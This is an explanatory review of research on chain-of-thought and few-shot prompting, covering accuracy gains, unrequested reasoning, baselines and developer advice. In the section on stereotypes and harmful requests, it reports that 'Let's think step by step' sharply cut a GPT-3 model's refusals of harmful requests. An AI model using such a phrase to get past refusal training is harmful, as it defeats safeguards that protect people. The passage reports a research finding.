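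| The answer is after the proof. | Encourages reasoning | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | Misleading | 18.8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | Misleading | 18.7 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | Misleading | 9.3 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | Irrelevant | 17.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | Irrelevant | 13.1 |
| (no added sentence) | | 17.7 |

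Extra words in the prompt evidently don't change accuracy by themselves, since adding a remark about a restaurant had no effect. The score for "First," is more surprising, because that word doesn't ask for anything. But an answer that begins with "First," usually continues with a series of steps. This suggests that the phrase works less as an instruction than as an opening that makes a worked solution likely to follow.

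The exact ranking of the wordings probably matters little, since it comes from one model and one set of problems. Later teams tried several wordings on newer models and found only small differences.

### Which subjects benefit

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, looked at how far these results extend beyond arithmetic. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain from a chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks (such as tracking a coin through a series of flips), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In the other categories, accuracy averaged 56.1 per cent without steps and 56.8 per cent with them.

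Published comparisons may overstate the benefit of step-by-step prompts, since researchers are more likely to use them where they expect them to work. Sprague and colleagues therefore also ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Accuracy rose by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. It rose little or not at all on questions about common sense, language and reading comprehension.

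They call a problem symbolic if it translates naturally into a formal system that people agree on, as 12 × 4 does. A question can require reasoning in the everyday sense without being symbolic, such as where on a river one could fill a cup while holding it upright.

Steps improved scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Sprague and colleagues found that as much as 95 per cent of the total gain came from questions that had an equals sign in their text or in the model's response. This is good evidence that steps help when the model calculates, but weaker evidence about which questions benefit, because the split depends partly on the model's response, which a user can't see in advance.

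There were a few real exceptions. Asking for steps helped 10 of the 14 models on StrategyQA and 6 on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries. Both datasets contain questions designed to take several steps, though the steps involve no formal calculation.

Sprague and colleagues do not count the small average gain outside mathematics and logic as a success for step-by-step prompting. Writing steps uses more computation than answering directly, and they argue that a fair test would give both methods the same amount, for example by combining direct answers from several prompts. The same objection applies to the large gains on mathematics, but combining direct answers seems unlikely to close a gap of 60 points.

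### Accuracy by number of steps

Mathematics and general knowledge questions differ in many ways besides the number of steps they take. Kurtulush could better separate the number of steps from these other differences by comparing problems within a single test. The study gave three models (Qwen-2.5 7B, Qwen-2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 8B) up to 800 questions from each of five tests. For direct answers, a short token limit left the models little or no room to write out their working.

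On GSM8K and MATH, asking for steps raised every model's accuracy by 54 to 68 points. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the gain was 0 to 4.6 points. Results varied by model on HumanEval, a test of writing short computer programs. The larger Qwen gained 23.2 points and Llama gained 9.1, but the smaller Qwen lost 28.7, a loss that Kurtulush does not explain.

The next table shows the larger Qwen model's accuracy, in per cent, on problems grouped by how many calculations (GSM8K) or equations (MATH) their solutions contain.

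| Calculations or equations | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, with steps | MATH, direct | MATH, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2 | 97.9 | 45.5 | 88.3 |
| 2–3 | 53.8 | 94.8 | 31.0 | 88.4 |
| 4–6 | 18.0 | 91.5 | 21.7 | 85.1 |
| 7 or more | 7.1 | 92.9 | 15.4 | 82.7 |

Direct accuracy falls steeply as the count rises, while accuracy with steps hardly changes. This is consistent with a limit on how many successive operations a single pass can do. The bottom row for GSM8K covers only 14 problems, but the MATH figures show the same pattern with larger groups.

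The counts are only a rough measure of serial depth. A problem with four separate multiplications counts as four even if none of them depends on the result of another. Problems with more calculations also tend to have more text, so they may be harder to understand as well as to compute.

Another possible explanation is that the models had seen the questions in training. Kurtulush checked this for GSM8K using a version with different names and numbers, and the gains were still between 59 and 66 points. There was no such check for MMLU and ARC. The models got 68 to 95 per cent of those questions right when answering directly, which left less room for a gain. They may also have memorized some of the answers.

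Kurtulush's comparison between tests is less secure than the comparison within them, because it depends on how the tests are classified by the kind of computation they require. Kurtulush assigned each test a single type and had another model, Gemma 2, independently classify a sample of the questions. Agreement between the two sets of classifications was 0.293 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, against a target of 0.7. The classifications matched on 96 per cent of the GSM8K questions but only 1.5 per cent of the ARC questions.

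Most of the disagreement on ARC didn't matter, since both types were shallow and led to the same prediction. HumanEval is more of a problem, since Kurtulush had placed it between shallow and deep but counted it as deep in the final analysis because Gemma 2 had classified most of its questions that way. The results by number of calculations are the stronger part of the study because they don't rely on these types.

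### Newer models

Many newer models write out steps without being asked, so asking for steps may not help even when the steps themselves do. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave three models the GSM8K problems with no instructions. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy from 83.8 to 86.1 per cent for Mathstral, a mathematics model, and from 88.6 to 90.9 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5.

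Kurtulush had tested the same Qwen model on the same problems and found a gain of 68 points, from 23.1 to 91.1 per cent. Accuracy with steps was almost identical in the two studies, so nearly all of the difference in gains comes from the baseline. Kurtulush measured the benefit of being able to write steps, whereas Pushkin and colleagues measured the benefit of asking for them.

The third model, Llama 3.1 8B, gained 14 points from the phrase. One reason may be that it sometimes answered before reasoning. In an example from Pushkin and colleagues, it began with a wrong answer of 16 litres, worked out the correct figure of 15, and then returned to 16.

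*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, Wharton School, 2025) tested eight models on 198 very difficult science questions. Each model answered every question 25 times under each of three conditions: an instruction to answer directly, an instruction to think step by step, and neither instruction. Among the five models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step instruction raised average accuracy over direct answers by 4.4 points (GPT-4o-mini, not statistically significant) to 13.5 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash). Many of these models also wrote out some reasoning when given neither instruction.

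Meincke and colleagues asked each question 25 times, so they could also measure how consistent the answers were. With steps, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved on average, but the share of questions it got right all 25 times fell by 17.2 points. This can happen when steps help with hard questions but introduce occasional errors on easy ones. Suppose a model that answers directly gets an easy question right 25 times out of 25 and a hard one right 5 times. If it gets them right 23 and 20 times with steps, its average rises from 60 to 86 per cent, but it no longer gets any question right every time.

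Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference to the accuracy of reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought without being asked. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while responses took 20 to 80 per cent longer. These models reason internally even when the prompt tells them to answer directly, so the small effects don't mean that reasoning is useless to them.

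*QuantumBench* (Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of that. It varied the built-in reasoning effort of several models on 769 questions about quantum science, most of which involve calculation. Accuracy rose with each increase in effort and was markedly lower at the minimal setting. Reasoning models therefore still benefit from the steps on this kind of question, even if asking for them no longer helps much.

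Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found more erratic results in a larger comparison of prompts, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, which tested 20 models with and without "Let's think step by step". On GSM8K, the phrase barely changed accuracy for GPT-4.1 (86.8 to 87.0 per cent) or GPT-4o (88.6 to 89.1). But GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by more than 12 percentage points on algebra problems and rose by almost 8 on elementary science questions, where Gemma 3 12B's fell from 85 to 33 per cent.

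Some of these swings may come from the scoring. Khan and colleagues generally took the first item of the right form, such as a capital letter from A to E, as the answer. A response that discusses option A before choosing D could then count as A, which is more likely when the model writes steps. The GSM8K results are easier to trust because they agree with other studies.

### Tasks on which steps make answers worse

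People do worse on several tasks when they put their thinking into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, adapted six of these tasks for language models. They expected step-by-step reasoning to hurt models' performance only where the cause of the human difficulty would also apply to a model.

| Task | Effect of written steps |
|---|---|
| Judge whether a string of letters fits an artificial grammar, given 15 examples | GPT-4o fell from 87.5 to 64.4 per cent. Six other models lost about 2 to 8.8 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not change significantly |
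| Pick out the same person's face from five images | All six models scored lower, five of them significantly |
| Learn labels for ten vehicles where the obvious rule has exceptions | GPT-4o needed 12.5 passes through the list instead of 2.9, and two Claude models also needed more than twice as many |
| Judge whether two statements contradict each other | GPT-4o rose from 53.2 to 93.9 per cent on one dataset, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2 to 68.2 |
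| Estimate from a picture how water behaves in tilted cups | No significant change |
| Choose the best of four flats from a long list of features | Two Claude models improved, GPT-4o changed little, and Llama 3.1 70B often failed to give an answer |

The vehicle task is the clearest example of step-by-step reasoning lowering accuracy. One feature of the vehicles predicted the correct label 80 per cent of the time, and each vehicle also had a unique colour. After each guess the model saw the correct label, and all earlier guesses and corrections stayed in its input. When GPT-4o answered directly, it got all ten labels right by the second or third pass. When it reasoned first, it stayed at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by relying on the 80 per cent rule. Liu and colleagues think the written reasoning steered the model towards that rule and away from the correct answers already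 in its input.

The request for steps seems to have changed the model's approach from looking up each vehicle to searching for a general rule. Added computation can't explain the result, because the model did worse with more forward passes and the same question and information.

The largest drop that Liu and colleagues report is 36.3 points, on a sample of the grammar problems. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7 per cent, while GPT-4o answering directly scored 94.0 per cent. Because these are different models, the gap may not be due to reasoning alone. GPT-4o's own drop of 23.1 points is a safer estimate of the effect of reasoning because it compares the model with itself.

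Liu and colleagues selected tasks on which they expected steps to reduce accuracy, so their results don't indicate how often this happens in ordinary use. They found that failures were significantly more common, and larger, among their 50 results than among 378 from Sprague's study. This supports using psychology to find tasks on which steps reduce accuracy.

Tests on more recent models are related to these experiments but don't repeat them. *SyntaxBench* (2026) compared models with built-in thinking on and off on tasks that involve individual characters, such as recognising palindromes. It found that Qwen3.6-27B did better on some of these tasks with thinking off, and that thinking made practically no difference to Gemma4-31B. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped with questions about social intent but hurt on some trick questions and naive physics,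 where the first answer was sometimes right.

The length of the reasoning may also affect accuracy. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites several studies in which accuracy first rises as reasoning gets longer and then falls. This alone doesn't show that long reasoning causes errors, because models also write more on harder questions. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) has stronger evidence from questions about what other people believe or intend. Failures were more common with longer reasoning there too, and limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem.

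### Stereotypes and harmful requests

Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, gave GPT-3 models questions that invite a stereotype but don't contain enough information to answer. The correct choice is an option such as "Cannot answer". One question asks whether it is more accurate to say that a helpful elderly clerk or a helpful teenage clerk found an item quickly.

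Adding "Let's think step by step" made text-davinci-002 choose that option less often, by 18 points on average. Shaikh and colleagues read 150 responses to these questions in which the steps had led to a worse answer. In 37 per cent of them, the model had made up details and then answered as though they were part of the question. This comes closer to changing the question than anything in the arithmetic results.

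The effect depended on the model and the rest of the prompt. In the newer text-davinci-003, asking for steps slightly improved the average result on stereotypes, although results still got worse in some test formats. Telling the model to choose the unknown option when information was missing reduced the average loss to about 12 points in the older model and 1 point in the newer one.

For another test, Shaikh and colleagues used text-davinci-002 to generate 200 questions that ask for help with harmful acts, and removed repetitive ones by hand. Text-davinci-003 discouraged the act in 78 per cent of its responses without the phrase and 25 per cent with it. The researchers suspect that the phrase gets around the training that taught the model to refuse. The phrase's position may also matter, because it stood at the beginning of the model's answer, as in Kojima's method, and a refusal is not a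 natural way to continue a text that has begun to work through the request.

These GPT-3 results are four years old, and they don't generalise to every measure of bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning reduced implicit bias, the associations a model shows without stating them, on some tests. The study started from Liu's finding that reasoning makes models worse at picking up statistical patterns. If tests of implicit bias measure such patterns, reasoning might also weaken the bias, but the experiments showed important limits to that explanation.

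### What a difference in accuracy can show

An accuracy score compares the model's answer with one fixed correct answer, so if steps lead the model to understand a question differently, the result counts only as an error. Kojima and colleagues give the example of a CommonsenseQA question about where one is likely to find a well-used toy car. Answering directly, the model chose "child's room", the expected answer. With steps, it reasoned that a child's room is in a house and chose "house". Its reasoning was sound, but it chose a place that contains the toy car instead of the most specific one.

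*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) tests whether thinking changes how models interpret words such as "some". In conversation, "some of the guests left" usually implies that not all of them did, but it is literally true even if they all left. The hypothesis is that thinking makes models more likely to adopt the literal reading. The study also compares questions about whether a statement is true with questions about what the speaker meant, because the first kind may itself encourage a literal reading.

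A gain in accuracy is just as ambiguous. Suppose a model answers 72 to the problem about free train seats when it has to answer at once, and 45 when it writes steps. It may have first misinterpreted the question as asking for the total number of seats, and writing steps may have corrected that. Or it may have interpreted the question correctly but completed only the multiplication before it had to answer. Both explanations predict the same wrong answer and the same gain. Kurtulush notes that this kind of comparison also can't separate the effect of the steps' content from the effect of the extra computation.

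Sprague and colleagues came closer to separating understanding from calculation. They had models first turn a problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program. For the train problem, the program would multiply 4 by 18 and subtract 27. The model then either answered directly from the plan or worked through it step by step. In a third version, ordinary software ran the plan instead.

If software gets the right answer from a model's plan, the model has almost certainly interpreted the problem correctly, so a wrong answer by the model from the same plan is due to an error in calculation. On many of the mathematics and logic datasets, having a plan accounted for only a small part of the gain, and the models needed to work through the steps to do well. The software did better still in most cases, which shows that the models could often state correctly what to calculate but not calculate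 it reliably. Most of the gain on problems of this kind comes from carrying out the solution, although writing the plan may also have helped the models interpret the question.

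## Models that write out steps unasked

The gain from a step-by-step prompt measures the benefit of written steps only if the model writes none when asked for a direct answer. Many models write steps even when an evaluator asks for only the answer, which makes the comparison between the two prompts misleading in two ways.

Suppose a model gets 30 per cent of problems right when it answers at once and 90 per cent when it writes steps. An evaluator asks for the answer alone, but the model still writes steps on 80 per cent of the problems. If all the problems are equally hard, its accuracy is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 per cent. With "Let's think step by step" it gets 90 per cent, so the measured gain is 12 points, although writing steps raises accuracy by 60 points over answering at once.

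The same 12 points can overstate the phrase's effect. If the model writes out steps on every problem when given only the question, it scores 90 per cent without the phrase. All 12 points then come from dropping the request for a bare answer.

Ariel and colleagues found that in 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer. They then measured how much this matters.

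### Two baselines for the same questions

Their main experiment used 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with up to 35 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of logic and language tasks) and the 398 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500 that have numerical answers.

Each model answered every question under three conditions. The first used the prompt "Let's think step by step". The requested baseline asked for only the answer, and the forced baseline supplied the opening of the response and allowed at most 16 more tokens. The researchers repeated all three conditions with 24 randomly drawn versions of the prompt, because small changes in format can affect accuracy.

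Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it exceeds 16 tokens, the limit in the forced baseline. They write w for the share of a model's requested answers that are long. On average, w was 43 per cent on both GSM8K and MATH-500, and 32 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, w ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across models.

A long answer may just repeat the question instead of reasoning. To check, the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 5, read 2,525 of the requested answers without knowing the correct answer or which model had written them. It looked for at least one step towards the answer that the question did not state. At most 1 per cent of the short answers had one, compared with 63 per cent of the long answers on GSM8K, 68 per cent on MATH-500 and 44 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard. Two people labelled 150 of the same answers and agreed with Claude about as often as with each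 other. So w is an upper limit on how often a model reasons, and is sometimes well above the true rate.

The unrequested working improved accuracy. On the MATH-500 questions where the requested answers were long, the models were right 38.0 per cent of the time, compared with 17.7 per cent in the forced baseline and 46.9 per cent with a chain of thought. Where the requested answers were short, they were right 24.3 per cent of the time, about as often as the forced answers (27.9 per cent).

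Models also wrote more on harder questions. Ariel and colleagues rated a question's difficulty by how often the other models got it wrong in the forced baseline. Each 10-point increase in difficulty raised the odds of a long answer by 11 per cent on both mathematics tests. Models therefore tend to reason unasked on the questions where a direct answer is most likely to be wrong.

### Estimating the hidden part of the gain

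Let C be a model's accuracy with a chain of thought, F its accuracy in the forced baseline and R its accuracy in the requested baseline. If long requested answers are as accurate as a chain of thought, and short ones as accurate as forced answers, then

R = w · C + (1 − w) · F

Subtracting both sides from C gives

C − R = (1 − w) · (C − F)

The gain over the requested baseline is then 1 − w times the gain over the forced baseline. Ariel and colleagues tested this on Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode switched off. When asked for the answer alone, the model gave long answers to 79 per cent of the MATH-500 questions. It gained 16.0 points over the forced baseline, so the formula predicts a gain of (1 − 0.79) × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points over the requested baseline. The measured gain was 2.7 points.

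| Test | Long requested answers (%) | Gain over forced baseline | Predicted gain over requested baseline | Measured gain over requested baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79 | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | 76 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39 | 16.2 | 9.9 | 8.0 |

Qwen4-Max was already writing out steps on most of the competition mathematics questions, so the 2.7 points do not show how much written steps help it. Claude read 80 of the model's long mathematics answers and found a reasoning step in every one.

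The formula fits the 29 open models less well. In the typical model, long requested answers on MATH-500 closed only about half of the gap between forced accuracy and chain-of-thought accuracy, so the assumption that they are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers is too generous. The correction still removed most of the disagreement between the two baselines on MATH-500 and a good part of it on GSM8K.

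It failed on HotpotQA, a test whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. The answers are often long names, so length is a poor sign of reasoning. The typical model also gained less than a point from a chain of thought.

### Which models seem to benefit

Some models reason unasked far more than others, so the choice of baseline can change which of two models appears to gain more. Suppose two models both reach 80 per cent with a chain of thought. Model A has a forced accuracy of 20 per cent and gives long answers 90 per cent of the time under the requested baseline. Model B has a forced accuracy of 50 per cent and never gives long answers under the requested baseline. A gains 60 points over the forced baseline and B gains 30. By the formula, A gains only 6 points over the requested baseline, while B still gains 30.

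Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models in this way. Changing the baseline reversed the order for 20 per cent of pairs on GSM8K, 21 per cent on MATH-500 and 18 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard. Some of these reversals involved nearly equal gains, but on MATH-500 the order also changed for 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines. Random variation is an unlikely cause, because 92 to 96 per cent of pairs kept the same order when two versions of the prompt were measured against the same baseline.

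This affects an old dispute about whether written steps help strong or weak models more. On MATH-500, a model with forced accuracy 10 points higher gained about 11 points more from written steps, measured against the forced baseline. When Ariel and colleagues used the requested baseline for both figures, the difference in gains shrank to 0.3 points. Strong models can therefore seem to no longer need written steps when they are only writing them without being asked.

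The baseline also changed whether a different prompting method appeared to work. Ariel and colleagues put five solved GSM8K questions, showing only the answers, before the real one. Accuracy fell by 5.67 points on average in the requested baseline but rose by 2.87 in the forced baseline. The models copied the examples' short format, and the share of long answers dropped from 43.7 to 4.0 per cent. Accuracy fell in the requested baseline because the models wrote out their working less often. The forced baseline already prevented them from doing so, so only the modest benefit of the examples remained.

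The baselines disagreed in similar ways for six larger models, one with 675 billion parameters. Size did not predict how often these models reasoned unasked. On GSM8K, the 70-billion-parameter Llama gave long answers 41 per cent of the time and the 8-billion-parameter Llama did so 27 per cent of the time, but the largest Mistral model never did.

### What rewording the request changes

Models with a high w may differ from other models in some other way that matters, so Ariel and colleagues also varied w within each model by rewording the one sentence that asks for the final answer. They tried four wordings on the two mathematics tests. In every model whose w moved by at least 20 percentage points, accuracy in the requested baseline rose with w, while forced accuracy stayed flat. This is the study's best evidence that unrequested reasoning raises accuracy in the requested baseline.

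Practically all answers on GSM8K were long when the prompt said nothing about working, and a third were still long when it told the models not to show any working under any circumstances. Average forced accuracy stayed between 22.8 and 25.1 per cent under all six requests, including these two extremes.

The prompt's wording made a large difference when the model was free to write before answering, and almost none when it had to answer at once. If the wording had mainly helped models interpret the problem, it should have improved the forced answers somewhat too. But the test covered only requests for an answer, and only mathematics, where questions are rarely ambiguous.

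The forced baseline is also flawed. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote working in very few of its requested answers, so its two baselines should have been almost the same. Yet on MATH-500 it got 36.2 per cent right when it wrote its own reply and 50.7 per cent when the researchers began the reply for it. The scoring accepted answers in the wrong format, so formatting mistakes probably don't explain the gap. For some reason the supplied opening itself helped the model. In other models the opening may do harm, and then part of the gain over the forced baseline will come from that harm rather than from the missing steps.

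The study also tested its many models under a narrow set of conditions. All the questions were in English, the answers had to go in a box, and the models nearly always picked the most probable token, though five models gave almost the same results on MATH-500 with random sampling.

### Reasoning with the thinking mode switched off

*Thinking Inertia* tested whether models answer directly when their built-in thinking mode is turned off. It covered three Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, whose lowest setting is "minimal" rather than off. The models answered yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems with open answers. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the text around each answer contained an inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Five human annotators agreed with these judgements 98.8 per cent of the time on average.

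| | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Open answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with visible reasoning, thinking off (%) | 5.2 | 45.6 | 99.7 |
| The same, with an instruction to answer without any reasoning (%) | 0.1 | 5.4 | 62.0 |
| Accuracy lost when the evaluator begins the answer (points, four models) | 9.2 | 17.8 | 51.0 |

Switching off the thinking mode had almost no effect on whether the models showed reasoning on open mathematics problems, because they wrote it in the ordinary answer instead. Most of these responses contained visible reasoning even when the models were strictly instructed not to show it.

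The three types of question also differ in subject, so the researchers rewrote one set of questions in all three forms. One problem gives the diagonal of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and asks for the area. The yes-or-no version asks whether the area is 50. Over the whole set, Qwen3-32B showed reasoning in 37 per cent of its responses to the yes-or-no version, 87 per cent with multiple choice and 90 per cent when it had to produce the answer itself. Offering an answer to check can therefore change how much a model writes, even when the prompt doesn't mention reasoning. It also changes the question somewhat, since checking a proposed area is not the same as finding one.

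The accuracy figures suggest that the visible reasoning was useful. With the strict instruction, accuracy stayed at about 85 per cent on yes-or-no questions but fell by about 15 points on open problems in the five models that allow thinking to be fully disabled. Removing all the steps would probably have lowered accuracy further, because many of those responses still contained some.

The 51-point loss on open problems when the evaluator began the answer has the opposite weakness, because part of it comes from forcing models into an awkward format. Some models left the supplied answer box empty, or filled it with a guess and then worked out a different answer below it, and the researchers scored only the first box.

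The models readily left out the steps where doing so made little difference to accuracy and kept them where leaving them out hurt accuracy. These results fit an explanation based on usefulness at least as well as one based on "inertia," which suggests a habit that continues whether or not it is useful. On four-option questions from MMLU, the models gave the fewest answers without steps in science and mathematics, even though they were most accurate there.

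Asking for steps didn't always produce them either. With thinking off, GPT-5.4 still answered most yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions without steps when the prompt included "Think step by step".

### What developers advise

Model makers have changed their advice accordingly. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for the o3 and o4-mini generation, calls "think step by step" unnecessary for reasoning models and warns that it can sometimes hinder them. The warning may be a little strong, since Meincke and colleagues measured small gains from the instruction on o3-mini and o4-mini.

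Newer guidance focuses more on discouraging users from dictating the steps. OpenAI now recommends giving a clear goal and firm constraints without prescribing every intermediate step, though its guide to GPT-5.5 makes an exception when the exact path matters. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* prefers a general request such as "think thoroughly" to a step-by-step plan written by the user, because it says Claude's own reasoning is often better than what a person would prescribe. It still suggests asking Claude to reason before answering as a fallback when thinking is off. None of these pages gives figures for the comparison, so they are evidence of what developers have come to expect but don't measure how much a prompt helps.

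The fallback is becoming less relevant because some models no longer let users turn thinking off. The table draws on Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and guide to reasoning models, and Google's documentation for the older Gemini 3 generation.

| Model | Can the user turn thinking off? |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Only the thinking before the response, and not at the two highest effort levels |
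| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, except at the two highest effort levels |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not completely |

A model marked "No" in this table does not always reason at length. Anthropic's models adjust their thinking to the difficulty of the request and may answer an easy question directly. At high effort, however, Fable 5.2 thinks before almost every reply.

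An evaluator also can't conclude from a short reply that the model took no steps. Anthropic returns at most a summary of the thinking, and for its newer models it returns no thinking text by default. A user who asks about the free train seats may see only "45", even if the model first wrote out the multiplication and the subtraction. Asking to see the steps may not help, because several of the newer Claude models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer.

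The forced baseline is also becoming unavailable. Since Claude 4.6, Anthropic has rejected requests in which the user writes the beginning of the model's final reply. With a model such as Fable 5.2, whose thinking can't be switched off either, an evaluator can only ask for a direct answer or lower the effort setting.

### The phrase and the prohibition

A model that already writes out steps would do so without "Let's think step by step", which probably explains why Pushkin and colleagues found small gains from the prompt for two of their three models. Forbidding the steps can make a much bigger difference. *Thinking Inertia* reports that doing so lowered scores on open problems by about 15 points. On calculation problems, telling a current model not to reason may therefore change its behaviour more than any other instruction.

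Telling a model to answer directly works only if the model obeys. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 still thought at medium effort or above when told to answer without deliberating, and the company advises users to lower the effort level instead. With such a model, asking for steps or forbidding them may change little.

Unrequested steps are also evidence about whether the phrase gives a model an ability or selects one it already has. A model that works through a hard problem when given only the question doesn't need the phrase to learn how, and researchers have elicited steps by changing how the software picks tokens or by steering the model's activations. But the models that Ariel and colleagues tested had all received further training to follow instructions, and that training may have included many worked solutions. The GPT-3 model that Kojima and colleagues used in 2022 failed most multi-step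 arithmetic problems until they added the phrase. Later training may have made writing out steps the default, so how current models behave is weaker evidence about what the phrase did for that GPT-3 model.

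## Whether worked examples are needed

A worked example shows a model a complete solution, so it seems more likely than "Let's think step by step" to teach the model something. If it does, a few-shot prompt gives the model a new ability, at least while the examples remain in its input. Alternatively, the model may already have the ability, and the examples only indicate which of its abilities to use. Researchers call this view task location.

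If examples teach the model a task, errors in them should greatly reduce performance, and a prompt without examples should work less well. If examples only locate a task the model has already learned, anything else that identifies the task should work as well, and errors should matter little as long as the task is still recognisable.

### Translation without examples

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, reported that the model did better with more examples. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that GPT-3 was often not learning from the examples at all. They tested this on translation because a few translated sentences cannot teach anyone French, so the model has to rely on the vocabulary and grammar it learned in training.

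They compared several prompts on two versions of GPT-3. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one (higher is better).

| Prompt | Examples | Babbage (smaller model) | Curie (larger model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's original format | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's original format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| The labels "French:" and "English:" | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
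| The labels "French:" and "English:" | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| The labels "French:" and "English:" | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| A sentence introducing a "masterful French translator" | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

In OpenAI's format, the larger model's score rose from 18.7 to 27.9 with examples, as if it were learning from them. When the prompt simply labelled the two languages, the model scored 33.3 without any examples, and ten examples added only 0.1. A single example made the translations worse, and the output showed that the model had treated the example as an earlier part of the same text rather than as a separate illustration.

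This is good evidence that examples had helped by making an unclear prompt clearer, but weaker evidence that they add nothing more. Reynolds and McDonell report results for only one task and could not test prompts with 64 examples, for which OpenAI had reported a score of 38.3. That score is higher than any in the table, but the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because Reynolds and McDonell got lower scores than OpenAI when they repeated its other prompts.

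### A probability for each possible task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, put a similar idea into mathematical form. A model's training text contains many kinds of document, and to predict the next word well, the model has to infer which kind it is reading. Xie and colleagues propose that it treats a list of examples in the same way and infers what they have in common. In a simplified form,

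p(y | x, E) = Σ_t p(y | x, t) · p(t | E, x)

Here y is an answer, x the question, E the examples and t a task the model might be doing. p(t | E, x) is the probability that t is the intended task, given the examples and the question. p(y | x, t) is the probability of the answer y if the model is doing task t. The sum works like the one for answers reached through written steps, but it is over tasks instead of chains.

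Xie and colleagues use a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". Suppose the only possible tasks are to give a nationality or an occupation. Without the two examples, the model might assign a probability of 0.2 to nationality and 0.8 to occupation. It answers "Polish" with probability 0.9 if the task is nationality and never if the task is occupation. The probability of "Polish" is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.18.

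Suppose each example is 20 times as likely to appear in a list of nationalities as in a list of occupations. The odds of nationality start at 1 to 4. One example raises them to 20 to 4, and two raise them to 400 to 4.

| Examples | Probability that the task is nationality | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Accuracy on such questions would rise from 18 to 89 per cent without the model learning to name nationalities any better, since its ability to do so is 0.9 in every row. The same reasoning applies to written steps if one of the possible tasks is to write out a solution before answering. A worked example makes that task more probable, and the prompt "Let's think step by step" could do the same.

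Under the task-location formula, no number of examples can raise the probability of a task that the model gives zero probability beforehand. Examples also cannot help the model do a task better once the model has identified it, because E does not appear in p(y | x, t). Xie and colleagues' own equation is less strict, since it keeps the whole prompt in that term. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) does the same in a version written as a sum.

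A list of examples is unlike most training text. Biographies, for instance, rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that a model which has learned its training data perfectly will still find the right task as the number of examples grows, provided each example carries more information about the task than the unnatural jumps obscure. Longer examples make this condition easier to meet, so the questions in the examples are informative as well as the answers.

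Xie and colleagues then trained small models on artificial text generated from five hidden patterns, each standing in for a task. The models were more accurate when prompts contained more examples or longer ones. They failed when the examples followed patterns absent from the training text, as expected if examples help a model locate a task it has already learned. In some settings, the models did worse with a few examples than with none, and accuracy recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the structure of the prompt distracts the model at first.

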